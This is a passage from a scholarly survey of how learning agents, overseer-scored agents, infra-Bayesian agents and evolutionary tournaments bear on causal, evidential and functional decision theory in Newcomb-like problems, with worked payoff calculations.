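The overall average is 5 + 5p, so always one-boxing is the best policy. But under any fixed policy, two-boxing averages 5 more than one-boxing in the learner's record, so a learner that follows its record shifts towards two-boxing and its overall average falls. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner keeps exploring, becomes greedy in the limit, and ends up with accurate estimates, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. The only ratifiable policy here is always two-boxing, which averages 5. They add that if the predictor instead foresaw the act itself with fixed accuracy, the problem would become an ordinary learning task, in which the best act also has the higher average in the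 record.

So the same learning rule can lead to one-boxing or two-boxing, depending on what the predictor tracks. The result can also depend on how the learner uses its record. If a thousand rounds with p at 99% are followed by a thousand with p at 1%, two-boxing pays 5 more within each block. Across both blocks together, however, one-boxing averages about 9.8 and two-boxing about 5.2, because most of the one-boxing happened while the boxes were full. A program that averaged its whole history would therefore favor one-boxing, but one that relied on recent rounds would not.

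Bell and colleagues compare this to a trial of self-driving cars. Suppose a car is randomly assigned to drive carefully or aggressively each day, and other drivers don't know which. Careful driving might do better in the trial. But if such cars then drive carefully every day, other drivers cut in more often once they learn this, and the trial's averages no longer apply.

In other problems, a learner's policy may never converge. In Death in Damascus, if Death knows the agent's policy, only the 50–50 mix is ratifiable. A program that always gives most of its probability to the act with the highest estimated value never mixes evenly, so its policy never converges, although the frequencies of its acts may. Some programs that vary their probabilities more smoothly learn to mix evenly in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows their policy. But Bell and colleagues construct a three-act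 problem with a ratifiable policy that such programs almost surely fail to reach.

Which act earns more reward also depends on how the reward is calculated. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, considers an agent who maximizes a score from an overseer. If the overseer sees how much money the agent made and scores her accordingly, the agent's own theory determines whether she one-boxes. If the overseer sees only the act and awards its expected value, the overseer's theory determines the choice instead. An evidential overseer who believes the predictor is 90% accurate awards 900,000 for one-boxing and 101,000 for two-boxing, so even a causal agent one-boxes, since her act causes the score. A causal overseer awards 1,000 more for two-boxing, so even an evidential agent two-boxes. Oesterheld assumes that the agent already has a model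 of the world, and leaves open which theory describes existing learning programs.

### Choosing a policy for a predictor to read

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, report an agent that gets the higher average by comparing policies instead of acts. An infra-Bayesian agent judges its options by the worst case, like the pessimistic buyer of the previous section. The transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. A predictor of accuracy α reads the agent's probability of one-boxing, p, and forecasts one-boxing with probability

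p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

The agent gets $10 whenever the predictor forecasts one-boxing, and another $1 whenever it two-boxes, so its average return is

10[p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p) = 11 − 10α + (20α − 11)p

The average payoff rises with p if α is above 0.55 and falls with p if α is below 0.55. At α = 0.9, it goes from $2 for always two-boxing to $9 for always one-boxing. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the best policy.

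But the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, and Aryal and colleagues say it has nothing to learn here. It also knows exactly how the predictor works, so it has no uncertainty to be pessimistic about. It one-boxes because it evaluates p on the assumption that the predictor will read p. A causal agent who could set p before the predictor read it would make the same choice.

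Aryal and colleagues think that their agent one-boxes for the right reason and that an evidential agent doesn't, because the evidential agent gets the causal structure wrong. The returns can't show this, because at α = 0.9 they are $9 and $2, which are also the evidential values of the two acts when the predictor foresees each act 90% of the time.

But a predictor who reads policies differs from the predictor in the earlier sections. If α is 1 and p is 50%, he forecasts one-boxing half the time whatever the agent does, so this "perfect" predictor is right about her act only half the time. At any p strictly between 0% and 100%, her policy screens off her act from the contents of the box, so an evidential agent who knows her own p two-boxes. This is the same reasoning as Eells's defence, with the policy in place of the craving.

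### An evolutionary tournament

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) let simulated agents reproduce in proportion to their winnings. The main competitors were causal agents and agents that follow functional decision theory. The latter choose as if they were settling what their decision procedure does wherever it operates, including in a predictor's model of them. Topper also described evidential agents but left them out of the tournament, citing EDT's problems and its unpopularity.

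One game was Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. Box A held 1,000, and box B held 10,000 if a 99% accurate predictor expected the agent to take only B on seeing both full. The population of 3,000 agents started half causal and half functional, and each agent played 100 rounds per generation. Each generation, 1% of the agents reproduced, 1% died, and 0.1% changed type at random. Functional agents soon took over, even when the population started entirely causal.

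The payoffs settle this result in advance. A functional agent averages

0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 9,910

and a causal agent

0.01 × 11,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1,100

When Topper drew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy at random, functional agents quickly took over in three of six runs. They gain nothing if the predictor is too inaccurate or the rewards are too close together, because then they also take both boxes. The simulation left out evidential agents, which would have done no better than causal ones in this game because they also take both boxes once they see the money. With an opaque box, they would have taken only one box and done as well as the functional agents. The choice of game therefore matters more than the omission of evidential agents.

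In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Topper started with equal numbers of functional agents, unconditional cooperators, and defectors who stood in for causal agents. Each player received a signal of the opponent's type that was right 90% of the time. In the first generation, functional agents averaged 6.8, defectors 6.1 and cooperators 3.1. Functional agents did well because they cooperated only when the signal identified another functional agent. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, they always defected and had no advantage.

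This result depends on the stipulation that two functional agents who receive the same signal always act alike. Topper admits the odd consequence that even when all agents are functional and know it, they still defect whenever the signal wrongly indicates otherwise.

The third game shows most clearly how an assumption about prediction can look like a difference between theories. Each player names a number from 0 to 100 and tries to match two-thirds of the average. A third of the players choose at random, a third are causal agents, and a third are functional agents. Topper's causal agents ignore the other causal agents when they estimate the average, so they guess 23.68. Functional agents guess 21.05, which is exactly two-thirds of the average.

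Under CDT, the causal agents can predict the other guesses correctly, including each other's, while regarding them as independent of their own. If the causal and functional agents all guessed 20, the average would be (50 + 20 + 20)/3 = 30, and two-thirds of that is 20. In a population of 10,000, one agent's guess hardly moves the average, so CDT would also endorse guessing 20. The causal agents lose because they predict agents like themselves badly, and Topper concedes that their behaviour in this game is perhaps rather shallow.

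### From average returns to a single choice

Everitt, Leike and Hutter propose to judge theories by whether their followers win. They count one-boxing as the winning act in Newcomb's problem and petting the kitten as the winning act in a one-stage version of the parasite case, so each theory loses in one of the two cases. But in their model of the parasite case, people who pet the kitten average −7 and people who don't average −2, so comparing the average outcome of each act would make not petting the winner.

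Their verdict makes sense if we average over the followers of each theory and assume that the parasite infects half of each group. Causal agents all pet the kitten and average −4, while evidential agents all refrain and average −5. The correlation between petting and infection must then come from other people. In Newcomb's problem, we get the same ranking whether we average over acts or over theories, because the predictor foresees what followers of each theory will do. We therefore need a rule for who counts as the same kind of agent before we can say which theory wins a tournament.

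The comparison also needs a list of problems. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) proposes running agents through many environments that can simulate them and respond to what they would do. It argues that an agent must be able to reflect on itself to do well on average across such environments. That may be a good test of self-reflection, but a decision theory's average score would depend on how many of the environments resembled Newcomb's problem and how many resembled the parasite case.

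Once we have fixed the problem, the learning rule and what the predictor tracks, we can use repeated play to find out what an agent learns to do, whether her self-predictions become accurate, and what she earns on average. A designer who has to choose a program before a predictor reads it should care about these results. This is true under CDT too, because the choice of program causes the forecast. But an agent who already faces the boxes chooses after the forecast. Her record may show both that one-boxers end up richer and that each of them left $1,000 behind. Causalists and evidentialists expect both findings, so she couldn't learn from more rounds which finding should guide her choice today.
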